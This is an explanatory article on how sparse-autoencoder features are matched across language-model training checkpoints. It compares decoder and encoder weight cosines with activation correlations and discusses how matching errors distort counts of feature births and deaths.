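# Weight-based and activation-based criteria for matching dictionary features across checkpoints

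## Dictionary features and why they have to be matched

A dictionary feature is a property of a language model's input or internal state that researchers recover by training a second network on the model's activations. The second network learns a set of units, called the dictionary, and ideally each unit responds to one property, such as legal citations or adverbs of frequency. To study how a model develops, researchers can train a dictionary on each of several checkpoints (saved states of the model during training) and try to follow a feature from the earliest to the last. But the units of a dictionary come in an arbitrary order, so researchers have to work out which unit in one dictionary corresponds to which unit in the next. One of the two main matching criteria compares the units' weight vectors, and the other compares when the units fire on the same text. The two can disagree, and the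 right match then depends on what has to stay constant for a feature to count as the same one.

### The sparse autoencoder

A language model represents each token, a word or a fragment of one, as a list of numbers that successive layers update. The list at a given point in the network is called an activation vector. In Pythia-70m, a small open model from the research group EleutherAI, this vector has 512 entries. Much of the work on matching concerns the residual stream, the vector to which each transformer layer adds its output.

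According to the superposition hypothesis, a model encodes more features than its activation vectors have dimensions by giving the features nearly perpendicular directions. A single entry of the vector then takes part in many unrelated features. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the hypothesis remains unproven for large language models.

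The sparse autoencoder is a tool for pulling such features apart. It rebuilds each activation vector from a small number of active units, here called latents. For an activation vector x it computes

h = f(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dh + c

where x̂ is the reconstruction and h lists the activations of all the latents. Each row of the matrix E is the encoder vector of one latent. Together with the bias b and the sparsity rule f, it determines how strongly that latent fires. Each column of D is a decoder vector, and c is a constant offset. Written out latent by latent, the reconstruction is c + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + … , so the decoder vector dᵢ is what latent i adds for each unit of its activation. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce the squared error between x and x̂. There are usually far more latents than entries in x: Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different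 Features*, used 32,768 for one part of Pythia-160M and about 131,000 for Llama 3 8B.

Two sparsity rules, ReLU and TopK, are common in the literature. ReLU sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. It also needs a penalty on the sum of the activations, which pushes more of them to zero but shrinks the rest. TopK keeps the k largest values for each token and sets the others to zero, with no penalty on size. Under TopK, a latent can therefore be zero on a token just because k other latents had larger values, which matters when comparing firing patterns.

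Most training recipes also hold every decoder vector at length one. Without this constraint, training could lower a ReLU dictionary's penalty by shrinking all the activations and lengthening the decoder vectors to compensate, which would leave the reconstruction and the number of active latents unchanged. The constraint also helps with matching. In a ReLU dictionary, multiplying a latent's encoder vector and bias by a positive number and dividing its decoder vector by the same number leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so without a fixed decoder length the same latent could appear at any scale.

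### Why a latent's number carries no information

One freedom survives. Take a finished dictionary and shuffle its latents, moving each encoder vector, bias entry and decoder vector together. If P is the permutation matrix that does the shuffling, the new weights are

E′ = PE, b′ = Pb, D′ = DPᵀ

The rule f treats all latents alike: ReLU acts on each value separately, and TopK selects by size and not by position. Shuffling before applying f therefore gives the same result as shuffling afterwards:

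h′ = f(PEx + Pb) = P f(Ex + b) = Ph

x̂′ = DPᵀPh + c = Dh + c = x̂

The last step holds because PᵀP is the identity. Both dictionaries contain the same latents and reconstruct every input identically, but comparing their weight matrices entry by entry would suggest that they have nothing in common. Paulo and Belrose use this shuffled dictionary to explain why a matching step is unavoidable.

The training loss doesn't depend on the order of the latents either, since it is computed only from the reconstruction and totals over the latents. Which feature ends up at position 512 depends on the random initial weights and the course of training. Latent 512 in one dictionary is therefore unrelated to latent 512 in another, unless the two dictionaries started from the same initial weights or one started from the finished weights of the other.

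### Three kinds of comparison

How hard the matching is, and what a failed match means, depends on where the two dictionaries come from.

The simplest case is two dictionaries trained on the same frozen model. For example, in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 with the same data and settings, changing only the seed, the random number that fixes the initial weights. Every dictionary receives the same activation vectors, so a direction in activation space means the same thing for all of them. If a latent in one dictionary lacks a counterpart in another, the cause lies in the training of the dictionaries, because the model has not changed.

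Two dictionaries trained on different, independently trained models are at the other extreme. Here the coordinates of the residual stream have no common meaning. No operation in a transformer singles out the individual axes of the residual stream, and for models that use a common normalisation step called RMSNorm the symmetry is exact. Rotate the residual stream by any orthogonal matrix, adjust every weight matrix that reads from it or writes to it accordingly, and the model computes the same function, as *ARO* (2026) sets out in a study of optimisers. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) proves a similar theorem because such a rotation could disguise a copied model. Two training runs that arrive at the same behaviour have no reason to arrive at the same axes. Anyone who wants to line up two independently trained transformers has to estimate a rotation for the residual stream first,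 and this is one of the steps in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025). (The neurons inside a feed-forward block are different. A nonlinearity acts on each of them separately, so their axes do have meaning, and only their order is arbitrary.)

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, measured the effect on nine Pythia-70m models trained with different seeds. The measure was explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction, 0 for a guess no better than the average activation vector, and negative for anything worse. A dictionary from one model, applied to another's activations, had an average score between −2.11 and 0.75, depending on the layer. After McCann fitted a single rotation between the two models' activations, the score rose to between 0.85 and 0.99, and the fitted rotations looked statistically random. However, the paper also found that decoder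 vectors from dictionaries trained separately on the different models had best matches with an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 without any rotation. This fits badly with a random rotation between the models' axes, under which the best of a few thousand candidates in 512 dimensions should stay below about 0.2. One possible explanation is that the dictionaries started from the same initial weights and moved little in training. The rotation symmetry itself is a theorem, so it holds whatever explains this result.

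Checkpoints of one training run fall between these extremes. Each training step changes the weights only slightly, so the coordinates barely change from one step to the next, and a direction keeps its meaning over short intervals. It may lose that meaning over long intervals because small movements can add up. The prediction loss does not keep the axes fixed, since a coordinated rotation leaves the model's outputs unchanged.

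Changes in a model's activation coordinates do add up during training, and by some measurements they add up quickly. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, fitted linear probes (simple classifiers that read a piece of information off an activation vector) to a model and then kept training it. Within 1,500 steps the probes had decayed almost to chance. A linear map with an offset, fitted between old and new activations, restored them in all nine cases, so the information was still there. Rotation alone recovered about half of the loss, so the coordinates had also stretched or sheared. McCann compared steps 3,000 and 143,000 of one Pythia-70m run and found that a dictionary's explained variance fell from 0.907 on its own checkpoint to −0.86 on the other. A fitted rotation brought it back to 0.73. The remaining gap could reflect features that themselves changed as well as distortions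 that no rotation can undo. The damage is much milder late in training, at least in a toy model of 104,000 parameters that McCann trained on bracket sequences. There, a dictionary moved from step 30,000 to step 58,000 still scored 0.90 or more without correction.

This drift also prevents researchers from avoiding the matching problem by keeping one dictionary for the whole run. Some do keep one over short stretches of fine-tuning. *From Weights to Features* (2026), for example, uses a frozen dictionary as a fixed coordinate system for measuring how far a model has moved. But *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), which follows two model families through five generations of training on their own output, reports that the original dictionaries fit each later generation worse, even relative to control models trained on real data. A new dictionary trained at each checkpoint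 fits well but has to be matched to the dictionaries at neighbouring checkpoints. Because both the state of the model and the training run of the dictionary differ between checkpoints, either can cause a failed match.

### Similarity, assignment, threshold

Most matching procedures have three parts. Their starting point is a similarity score for every latent of one dictionary against every latent of the other, arranged as a matrix. For two dictionaries of 32,768 latents the matrix has more than a billion entries. The two criteria differ in how they fill it:

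- The weight-based criterion scores two latents by the cosine of the angle between their decoder vectors, or between their encoder vectors.
- The activation-based criterion scores two latents by the correlation of their activation profiles, the lists of their activations over a fixed set of token positions.

Matching features by the cosine similarity of their directions works only if a direction means the same thing in both dictionaries. If the axes have rotated, features can still be matched by correlating their activations, which requires only that both models have processed the same tokens.

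An assignment step then turns the matrix into pairs, usually with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. If one dictionary is a shuffled copy of the other and no two latents are duplicates, this pairing undoes the shuffle exactly. The algorithm also pairs latents that have no real counterpart, matching the leftovers with each other, so a final step discards pairs whose similarity falls below a threshold.

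For dictionaries on a frozen model, *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) follows Paulo and Belrose in combining decoder cosines with Hungarian assignment and a threshold of 0.7. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, apply the activation-based version to checkpoints. They trained a separate dictionary at each of seven points in the training of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, at four layers per model, correlated activations over 20,000 token positions, and accepted pairs with a correlation of at least 0.5. Joining the accepted pairs from checkpoint to checkpoint gives a lineage, a chain that follows one feature through training. (Crosscoders, which train one dictionary on several checkpoints together, avoid this step.)

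### What a wrong match does

Matching errors lead to false claims about the model. Stecher and colleagues count an active latent as a death if it has no accepted partner at the next checkpoint, and as a birth if it has none at the previous checkpoint. If the procedure misses a true match, it records one persistent feature as a death and a birth. Barez and colleagues warn of the same mistake in comparisons of a model before and after fine-tuning. They advise treating any apparently new feature as a hypothesis, because a feature's direction can rotate during fine-tuning and current dictionary methods cannot tell a rotated feature from a new one.

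A false match joins two different features into one lineage. The later feature then seems to have formed earlier than it did, and the earlier feature's disappearance goes unrecorded.

Both kinds of error accumulate along a chain. Tracking a feature across seven checkpoints requires six matches. If a procedure misses one true match in ten, and the misses are independent, it will track only 53% of the features that persist from start to finish through all seven checkpoints. If one accepted match in twenty is false, about a quarter of the chains that span all seven checkpoints will contain at least one false match.

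Missed matches can also distort rates of change. Stecher and colleagues report that births per training step fall roughly fortyfold within the first 1% of training and a further tenfold afterwards. The gaps between their checkpoints widen from 1,000 steps to as many as 40,000. If each comparison missed the same number of matches, dividing that number by more and more steps would by itself produce part of such a decline.

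A researcher can estimate how many births are false by training two dictionaries on the same frozen checkpoint. Because the model has not changed, there are no true births or deaths, and every unmatched latent is an error of the method. The error rate can be high. Paulo and Belrose compared two Pythia-160M dictionaries that differed only in their seed, and only 42% of latents matched under a strict weight-based rule. That figure does not apply to a correlation threshold of 0.5, but it shows how much turnover a procedure can report in an unchanged model.

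## Comparing latents by their encoder and decoder weights

Every latent has two weight vectors, so the weight-based criterion comes in two versions. Take latent i of one dictionary, with encoder vector eᵢ and decoder vector dᵢ, and latent j of another, with e′ⱼ and d′ⱼ:

decoder cosine = dᵢ · d′ⱼ / (‖dᵢ‖ ‖d′ⱼ‖)

encoder cosine = eᵢ · e′ⱼ / (‖eᵢ‖ ‖e′ⱼ‖)

Both scores range from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (identical directions), with 0 for perpendicular directions. When decoder vectors have length one, the decoder cosine is their dot product.

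The decoder cosine compares what two latents add to the reconstruction, while the encoder cosine compares the directions in activation space that make them fire more strongly. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) describe the decoder vector as writing to the residual stream and the encoder vector as reading from it. They treat a latent as the pair of vectors because either can carry information that the other lacks.

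### Why a latent's two vectors differ

If all decoder vectors were perpendicular, each encoder vector could equal its decoder vector. With more latents than dimensions, some decoder vectors must overlap, and the encoder has to compensate for the overlap.

Suppose an activation vector is x = h₁d₁ + h₂d₂, where d₁ and d₂ have length one and a cosine of 0.6. An encoder vector equal to d₁ would produce h₁ + 0.6h₂, so latent 1 would respond to the other latent's feature. To recover h₁ alone, e₁ needs a dot product of 1 with d₁ and 0 with d₂. In the plane of the two vectors, the solution is

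e₁ = (d₁ − 0.6d₂) / (1 − 0.6²)

The encoder vector's cosine with d₁ is √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8. Suppose a second dictionary contains the same d₁ but a different neighbour, also at a cosine of 0.6 with d₁ and tilted away from it in a direction perpendicular to the first neighbour's tilt. The same calculation gives a different encoder vector. Across the two dictionaries, the decoder cosine is 1 but the encoder cosine is only 0.64, so a threshold of 0.7 on encoder cosine would reject the pair.

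Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, derive the general condition. Leaving out the constant offset c, every active latent satisfies

0 = (eᵢ·dᵢ − 1)hᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (eᵢ·dⱼ)hⱼ + bᵢ + eᵢ·r

where r is the reconstruction error. The sum is the interference from other active latents. If encoder and decoder vectors are identical and there is no bias, training tends to make the decoder vectors of latents that fire together perpendicular. Free encoder vectors give training other options: it can turn or lengthen them, or adjust the bias. A latent's encoder vector therefore depends partly on which other latents fire alongside it.

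Measurements in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) fit this account. In a dictionary for dense embeddings, the cosine similarity between a latent's encoder and decoder vectors averaged 0.57, and latents with close neighbours had lower values.

### How closely the two vectors agree

The alignment between encoder and decoder weights varies between dictionaries. In Gemma Scope, a public set of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, Liu and Deng measured an average encoder–decoder cosine of about 0.8 for the 9-billion-parameter model, falling to about 0.55 in early layers. The cosines for Llama Scope, a similar set for Llama 3.1 8B, were well below the Gemma values throughout. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports median angles of 24° to 50° (cosines of 0.91 to 0.64) across several families of dictionaries.

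Training choices also affect how closely a latent's encoder and decoder vectors align. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* starts each decoder vector as a copy of its encoder vector, so any difference between them arises during training. In TopK dictionaries for Pythia-70m, adding a penalty on the squared size of the weights split the latents into a cluster with closely aligned vectors and a majority whose weights had collapsed to zero. In BatchTopK dictionaries, which apply the sparsity limit to a whole batch of tokens, the same penalty lowered the cosine similarities without splitting the latents into two groups.

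The study counts a latent as alive only if its encoder–decoder cosine exceeds 0.1, and this filter affects match rates. With the penalty, the share of alive latents that matched across seeds under a strict rule rose from under 2% to about 35%. But in the setting for which the study gives counts, the number of alive latents fell from 16,384 to 1,699. The number of matched latents therefore grew much less than the match rate, from at most 330 to roughly 600.

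Alignment also limits how far the two versions of the criterion can disagree. If two latents have identical decoder vectors and each has an encoder–decoder cosine of 0.8, the cosine between their encoders can be as low as 0.28. If the alignment is 0.99, the cosine between their encoders cannot fall below 0.96, so it hardly matters which vector is compared.

### The case for decoder vectors

Most matching studies use decoder vectors. Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, report the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda's argument for this choice. He argues that training shapes encoder vectors to limit interference as well as to detect features, whereas decoder vectors define a latent's downstream impact. On this view, comparing encoder vectors risks mistaking a change in a latent's neighbours for a change in the feature itself.

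Bussmann and Leask's experiment supports matching latents by decoder cosine. They compared GPT-2 dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents and found 657 latents in the larger one whose decoder cosine with every latent in the smaller one was 0.7 or less. Adding these to the smaller dictionary one at a time reduced its reconstruction error in 628 cases, so they probably carried information that it lacked. Of the 879 latents above 0.7, 598 increased the error when added, as duplicates would. Among similar latents, the decoder cosine also correlated strongly with a measure of how much they fired together.

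*Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports a similar check on dictionaries for CLIP ViT-B/16, a vision model. It paired latents once by decoder cosine and once by their activations on 50,000 images. For TopK dictionaries, the average activation similarity was 0.696 for the pairs matched by decoder cosine and 0.715 for those matched by activations. Matching by weights therefore gave only a slightly lower average, although an average can hide individual pairs on which the two criteria disagree.

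*Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2025) compares the two kinds of vector directly by matching dictionaries from neighbouring layers of Gemma 2. It scores each pairing by how often the matched latents fire together. Matching on encoder vectors alone worked poorly, while matching on decoder vectors alone worked as well as using both. The method minimises squared distance instead of maximising cosine similarity, so differences in the length of the encoder vectors may explain part of the gap.

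Zhang and Wang offer a geometric argument against comparing latents by encoder similarity. Activation vectors in a transformer cluster around a mean direction, and 95% of them typically fit within 1% to 33% of the sphere of possible directions. A latent whose encoder vector pointed close to the mean would fire on almost every token. Sparsity therefore forces encoder vectors to be nearly perpendicular to the mean, at median angles of 88° to 93°. Zhang and Wang conclude that sparsity determines an encoder vector's direction more than the feature's content does.

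This evidence is weaker than it looks. Decoder vectors lie at 90° to 94° from the same mean, and in a space of hundreds of dimensions almost any two unrelated directions are close to perpendicular. An encoder vector that avoids one direction can also still vary in all the others. Interference is a better reason to expect latents for the same feature to have different encoder vectors.

Nanda's argument has a limit too, because a latent's effect on the model's output also depends on how later layers use what it writes. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, show that if a fixed matrix J maps changes in the activation vector to changes in the output, then

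similarity of output effects = activation similarity × cosine(Jdᵢ, Jd′ⱼ)

The matrix J can change the angle between the decoder vectors. Even perpendicular decoder vectors can have the same effect on the output if J maps both to the same vector.

### What encoder vectors add

In a ReLU dictionary, a latent's encoder vector and bias completely determine when it fires and how strongly. Two latents that match in both therefore compute the same function of their input, even if their decoder vectors differ. Latents with a high decoder cosine similarity can still fire on different inputs or with different strengths.

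Zhang and Wang describe two latents in a TopK dictionary for Pythia-160M that have similar decoder weights but different encoder weights. One fires on definite articles and the other on possessives such as "whose". Their decoder cosine is 0.74, high enough to pass the usual threshold, but their encoder cosine is only 0.21. In the test sample they fired 316 and 57 times, respectively, but together only 7 times. Adding either decoder vector to the model's activations had a similar effect on its output, so the two latents write nearly the same thing in different contexts. If they came from different dictionaries, the decoder cosine would still match them despite their different functions.

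Paulo and Belrose guard against such matches by requiring the encoder and decoder pairings to agree. The drawback is that a low encoder cosine does not prove a difference in function. Before the bias and the sparsity rule apply, the correlation between the responses of two latents is

eᵢᵀΣe′ⱼ / √(eᵢᵀΣeᵢ · e′ⱼᵀΣe′ⱼ)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activation vectors. This equals the encoder cosine only if the activations vary equally, and without correlation, in all directions. If two encoder vectors differ mainly in directions in which the activations barely vary, the latents respond almost identically. A small difference along a direction of very high variance can have the opposite result.

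### Sign, centring and rescaling

Studies differ on whether to keep the sign of the cosine. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) keeps it, while *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* and *Beyond SAEs* match on the absolute value. If activations cannot be negative, the signed cosine is the right one, because a latent with decoder vector −d subtracts what a latent with d adds, and the absolute cosine would score them as a perfect match. Delisle and Tan cite earlier work that found such opposite pairs in Gemma Scope. The absolute value suits methods whose activations can take either sign, since flipping the signs of both an activation and its decoder vector leaves their product unchanged.

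Preprocessing also matters, because some recipes transform the activations before training the dictionary. The biases can absorb a subtracted mean, and dividing all activations by one constant changes only the lengths of the vectors. Neither changes the cosine between two given weight vectors, although training on the transformed data may produce different latents.

Whitening, which rescales the activations until they vary equally in all directions, changes the angles between vectors. For example, the vectors (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.6) have a cosine of 0.64. Shrinking the first axis tenfold reduces it to about 0.02. If each checkpoint has its own whitening matrix W, the weights need converting to the original coordinates before comparison. An encoder vector e becomes Wᵀe, and a decoder vector d becomes W⁻¹d. OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries instead divide each token's activation vector by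 its own length, which no single matrix can undo.

A single dominant direction can also disrupt matching. Delisle and Tan found that 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models lay along one direction. TopK dictionaries trained with different seeds reconstructed it from different sets of 38 to 106 latents, and almost none of these latents had a counterpart with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. They make up about 1% of a dictionary, but many are among its most important latents, measured by how much the model's prediction loss rises when a latent is set to zero. In the affected models, 4% to 39.5% of the 50 most important latents had a match. Removing the dominant direction before training the dictionaries raised this to between 73% and 99.5%. A study that follows only the most important latents could therefore report heavy turnover even when the model hasn't changed.

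### Folding thresholds into the weights

A cosine ignores scale. Balagansky and colleagues bring it back with parameter folding, part of their method SAE Match. Gemma Scope uses the JumpReLU rule, which passes a value unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold θ and otherwise sets it to zero. Folding rewrites each latent as

e* = e/θ, b* = b/θ, d* = θd, θ* = 1

This rescaling changes neither the reconstruction nor the cosines, but it does change the squared distances that SAE Match uses. For decoder vectors that originally had length one, the distance is

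‖θᵢdᵢ − θ′ⱼd′ⱼ‖² = θᵢ² + θ′ⱼ² − 2θᵢθ′ⱼ cos(dᵢ, d′ⱼ)

Every one-to-one pairing of all latents has the same sum of squared thresholds, so minimising the total distance means maximising the sum of the cosines weighted by θᵢθ′ⱼ. This gives latents with high thresholds more influence on the pairing.

Folding is used because thresholds in Gemma Scope grow with depth, as activation vectors do. With folding, matched latents fired together more often, and a language model that compared their descriptions judged more pairs similar. Even so, hardly any pairs in roughly the first ten layers had the same meaning. Folding could also help between checkpoints if activation vectors grow during training, but Balagansky and colleagues tested it only between layers. ReLU and TopK dictionaries have no learned thresholds to fold. Average activation size could be used instead, but measuring it requires data.

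### Cost and blind spots

The main advantage of comparing weights is that it requires no text and no runs of the language model. For two dictionaries of 32,768 latents in 768 dimensions, one matrix product gives all the decoder cosines. This takes 32,768² × 768 multiplications, or about 8 × 10¹¹, which a modern graphics processor can do in about a second or less. Memory can be a tighter limit, because the full matrix takes about 4.3 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. For 131,072 latents in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, the product requires about 85 times as many multiplications and the matrix takes 69 gigabytes. Computing the matrix in blocks and keeping only the best candidates avoids storing all of it.

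Comparing weights saves computation, but neither cosine similarity includes the bias. Two ReLU latents with identical encoder and decoder vectors can therefore fire at different rates because their biases differ. For example, one might fire whenever e·x exceeds 1, and the other, less often, only when it exceeds 5.

Comparing weights also misses the competition between latents under TopK. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that a decoder vector can have the right direction while its latent almost never ranks among the k largest. Weights do not show whether a latent ever fires, so a close match may involve a dead one.

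Suvorikova and colleagues prove that the decoder cosine does not constrain activation similarity, even when both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly. For example, both dictionaries might split one feature into a latent for English text and a latent for French text, with all four latents sharing the same decoder vector. The English latent in one dictionary and the French latent in the other then have a decoder cosine of 1 but never fire together. Conversely, if two features with perpendicular directions always occur together at equal strength, their latents have a decoder cosine of 0 but identical activations.

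## Comparing latents by their activations on shared inputs

The activation-based criterion leaves the weights aside and compares how latents respond to text. To match the dictionaries of two checkpoints, a researcher takes four steps:

1. Choose a corpus and draw a fixed set of token positions from it.
2. Run both checkpoints on the same text and record the activation vector at each position.
3. Encode each vector with the dictionary trained on that checkpoint.
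4. Correlate the activation profile of every latent in one dictionary with that of every latent in the other.

The text before each position must also be identical, because an activation vector depends on the preceding tokens. Stecher and colleagues draw their positions from a part of the Pile, Pythia's training corpus, that the models were not trained on. Some studies also leave out certain tokens. For example, *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), which correlated individual neurons across models, skipped padding, newlines and the marker at the start of each sequence.

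A latent's activations reflect its bias and its competition with other latents, which a cosine between weights does not measure, but they contain no information about its decoder vector.

### Pearson correlation, uncentred cosine and Jaccard overlap

Let uₜ and vₜ be the activations of two latents at position t, with means ū and v̄, and let U and V be the sets of positions where each latent fires. Three common measures of agreement are

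Pearson correlation = Σ(uₜ − ū)(vₜ − v̄) / √(Σ(uₜ − ū)² · Σ(vₜ − v̄)²)

uncentred cosine = Σuₜvₜ / √(Σuₜ² · Σvₜ²)

Jaccard overlap = |U ∩ V| / |U ∪ V|

Stecher and colleagues use the Pearson correlation, and Suvorikova and colleagues use the uncentred cosine. All three measures stay the same when one latent's activations are multiplied by a positive constant, so a change in activation scale during training doesn't affect them.

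Suppose latent A fires on three of 1,000 positions, with strengths 4, 1 and 1. Latent B fires with strength 4 on the position where A is strongest, and with strength 1 on two positions where A does not fire. Latent C fires on the same three positions as A, but with strengths 1, 1 and 4. Latents F and G each fire with strength 1 on 800 positions, independently, so they share 640.

| Pair | Pearson | Uncentred cosine | Jaccard |
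|---|---|---|---|
| A and B: same peak, other positions differ | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.20 |
| A and C: same positions, different peaks | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| F and G: frequent but unrelated | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

The Jaccard overlap weights faint and strong activations equally, whereas the strongest activations dominate the other two measures. For sparse latents, the Pearson correlation and the uncentred cosine are almost equal because the means that the Pearson correlation subtracts are so small. If neither latent fires on more than 0.5% of positions, the two measures differ by at most about 0.005. The difference matters for frequent latents such as F and G, which only the Pearson correlation shows to be unrelated.

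Suvorikova and colleagues trained a very small dictionary in which 16 of 64 latents fire on every token. With Hungarian assignment between dictionaries from different seeds, matched latents had an average uncentred cosine of 0.57 but an average Pearson correlation of 0.48.

### Why the models need no common coordinates

A latent's activation profile is a list with one number per token position. Its length depends on the sample, not the model's width, so we can directly correlate a latent from a model with 512-dimensional activation vectors with one from a model with 768-dimensional vectors.

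Changing the coordinates of a model does not affect the profile either. Suppose an invertible matrix A turns every activation vector x into Ax. A dictionary with encoder matrix EA⁻¹ then computes

f(EA⁻¹Ax + b) = f(Ex + b)

which gives every latent exactly the same activations as before. The encoder and decoder vectors may point in entirely new directions, but the correlation with the old latents is 1.

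This guarantee applies to a dictionary converted to the new coordinates. A dictionary trained from scratch in them may learn different latents. A rotation preserves the squared reconstruction error, so it does not change the training objective. Stretching some directions more than others changes the error, so training favours different latents.

The positions have to correspond, so in practice both models have to split text into the same tokens. Checkpoints of one training run normally share a tokenizer, the program that does the splitting. Researchers comparing different models have to choose ones that split text the same way.

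Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the method to models of different widths, including Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m. They ran each pair of models on 10,000 to 30,000 tokens of web text and paired every latent in one dictionary with its most highly correlated latent in the other. They then discarded pairs that responded most strongly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs with no keyword in common among their top five tokens, and pairs in which several latents had the same partner. Typically about 20% of pairs remained.

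Wang, Ge and colleagues (*Towards Universality*, 2025) compared two models with different architectures: Pythia-160M, a transformer, and Mamba-130M, which passes information between tokens through a running state instead of attention. For each Pythia latent, they searched the dictionaries of all 24 Mamba layers for the latent whose activations had the highest Pearson correlation with it over 1 million tokens. The best correlations averaged 0.68, far above a random baseline. The average was 0.73 between two Pythia models trained with different seeds, and 0.81 between two sets of dictionaries trained on the same Pythia model.

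The last figure, 0.81, shows that profiles differ even when the model is unchanged. It fell to 0.73 when TopK dictionaries replaced ReLU ones. Competition between latents under TopK may contribute to this drop, but the two types of dictionary may also learn different latents.

Wang and colleagues also found that the correlation depends on the kind of feature. Pairs with correlations near 1 mostly responded to single tokens. Pairs for more abstract features mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.8, because two latents can respond to the same theme but most strongly to different examples. GPT-4o's ratings of feature complexity showed the same trend across models. A single correlation threshold may therefore reject abstract features more often than simple ones, even if both kinds persist equally well between checkpoints.

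### Rare latents and sample size

The reliability of a correlation depends on how often the latents fire, as well as on the number of positions in the sample. A latent that fires on 0.01% of tokens will fire about twice in 20,000 positions. It has a 14% chance of not firing at all, in which case its correlation is undefined. If two such latents each fire twice with similar strength, their correlation is about 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether they share none, one or both of these positions, so a single token can change whether they are matched.

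A latent that fires on 0.5% of tokens does so about 100 times in the same sample. Suppose half of its firings truly coincide with those of a latent in the other dictionary, with equal strength throughout, so that the true correlation is about 0.5. The standard error of the estimate is then roughly √(0.5 × 0.5 / n) for n firings:

| Firing rate | Expected firings in 20,000 positions | Standard error |
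|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2 | 0.35 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 0.11 |
| 0.5% | 100 | 0.05 |

Real errors are larger because a few strong activations can dominate the sums, and because positions from the same document are not independent. A researcher would need a million positions to see the rarest of these latents fire 100 times.

Most latents in a large dictionary fire rarely, so a minimum firing rate removes most of the dictionary from the comparison along with the unreliable correlations. Stecher and colleagues require a rate of at least 0.5%. If 32 latents fire on each token, the firing rates in a dictionary of 32,768 latents add up to 32, so the average rate is about 0.1% and at most 6,400 latents can reach 0.5%.

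More pairs of latents fire together repeatedly in larger samples. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) counted how many pairs of latents from adjacent layers fired together more than ten times. For one pair of layers, at most 4% of latent pairs did so in 2 million tokens, compared with 14% in 10 million. The study used 10 million tokens after checking the resulting correlations against those from 100 million.

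The error can also be hard to notice. In a simulation by Suvorikova and colleagues, one document in 200 belonged to a type that strongly affected the similarity estimates. Of 200 samples of 64 documents each, 145 contained no such document, and in every one of these the 95% confidence intervals failed to cover all the true values. Resampling the documents, the usual way to estimate uncertainty, could not help because it only reuses documents already in the sample. With 4,096 documents per sample, coverage rose to 93.5%.

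### How the corpus affects the result

Even with unlimited data, the correlation between two latents depends on the kind of text. For example, suppose one latent fires on the word "cell" in every sense, and a latent in the other dictionary fires on it with the same strength, but only in the biological sense. On biology papers the two profiles are identical. On news reports about prisons, the second latent never fires. On mixed text, by a formula that Suvorikova and colleagues derive for split features, the uncentred cosine is

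√(share of the first latent's squared activation that falls on biological uses)

The cosine is 0.71 on a corpus where half of the uses are biological and 0.32 on one where a tenth are. With a threshold of 0.5, the latents would therefore match on the first corpus but not on the second, even though neither dictionary has changed.

Suvorikova and colleagues measured such an effect in trained dictionaries. They trained five dictionaries with different seeds on TinyStories-1M, a small language model trained on children's stories, and compared them on 768 story openings about animals and 768 about family. They used the same dictionaries and model for both topics, so only the text could cause a difference between the results.

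Their main measure treats the mean squared activation of each latent as mass and is based on a way of moving the mass of one dictionary onto the other with a low total penalty. Moving one unit of mass between two latents adds 2 × (1 − uncentred cosine) to the penalty. A smoothing term spreads the mass over several partners, so even a dictionary compared with itself has a penalty of about 0.38.

The average cost was 1.028 on animals and 1.054 on family, an increase of 2.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.023 to 0.030 for the difference. All ten pairs of dictionaries agreed less on family than on animals, and all 190 pairs did when there were 20 dictionaries. About 64% of the difference arose because different latents carried most of the activation on each topic, and the other 36% came from changes in how strongly latents fired together. Without the topic words, 78% of the difference remained,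 so those words explain little of it.

The share of latents that have a counterpart with an uncentred cosine of at least 0.7 is a simpler and more informative figure for matching. In the same experiment, it was 30.9% on animals and 28.7% on family. The average cosine under Hungarian assignment hardly changed (0.5701 and 0.5697). Decoder cosines cannot vary with the topic because they depend only on the weights.

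In the larger models (GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and TinyStories-33M, with ten dictionaries of 3,072 latents each), the confidence intervals for the difference in average cost between topics all included zero. Individual matches still shifted. In each setting, Suvorikova and colleagues ran 120 tests of whether the share of a latent's mass assigned to a given partner changed between topics, and between 55 and 73 were significant in the larger models. A stable average across corpora is therefore weak evidence that any particular match is stable.

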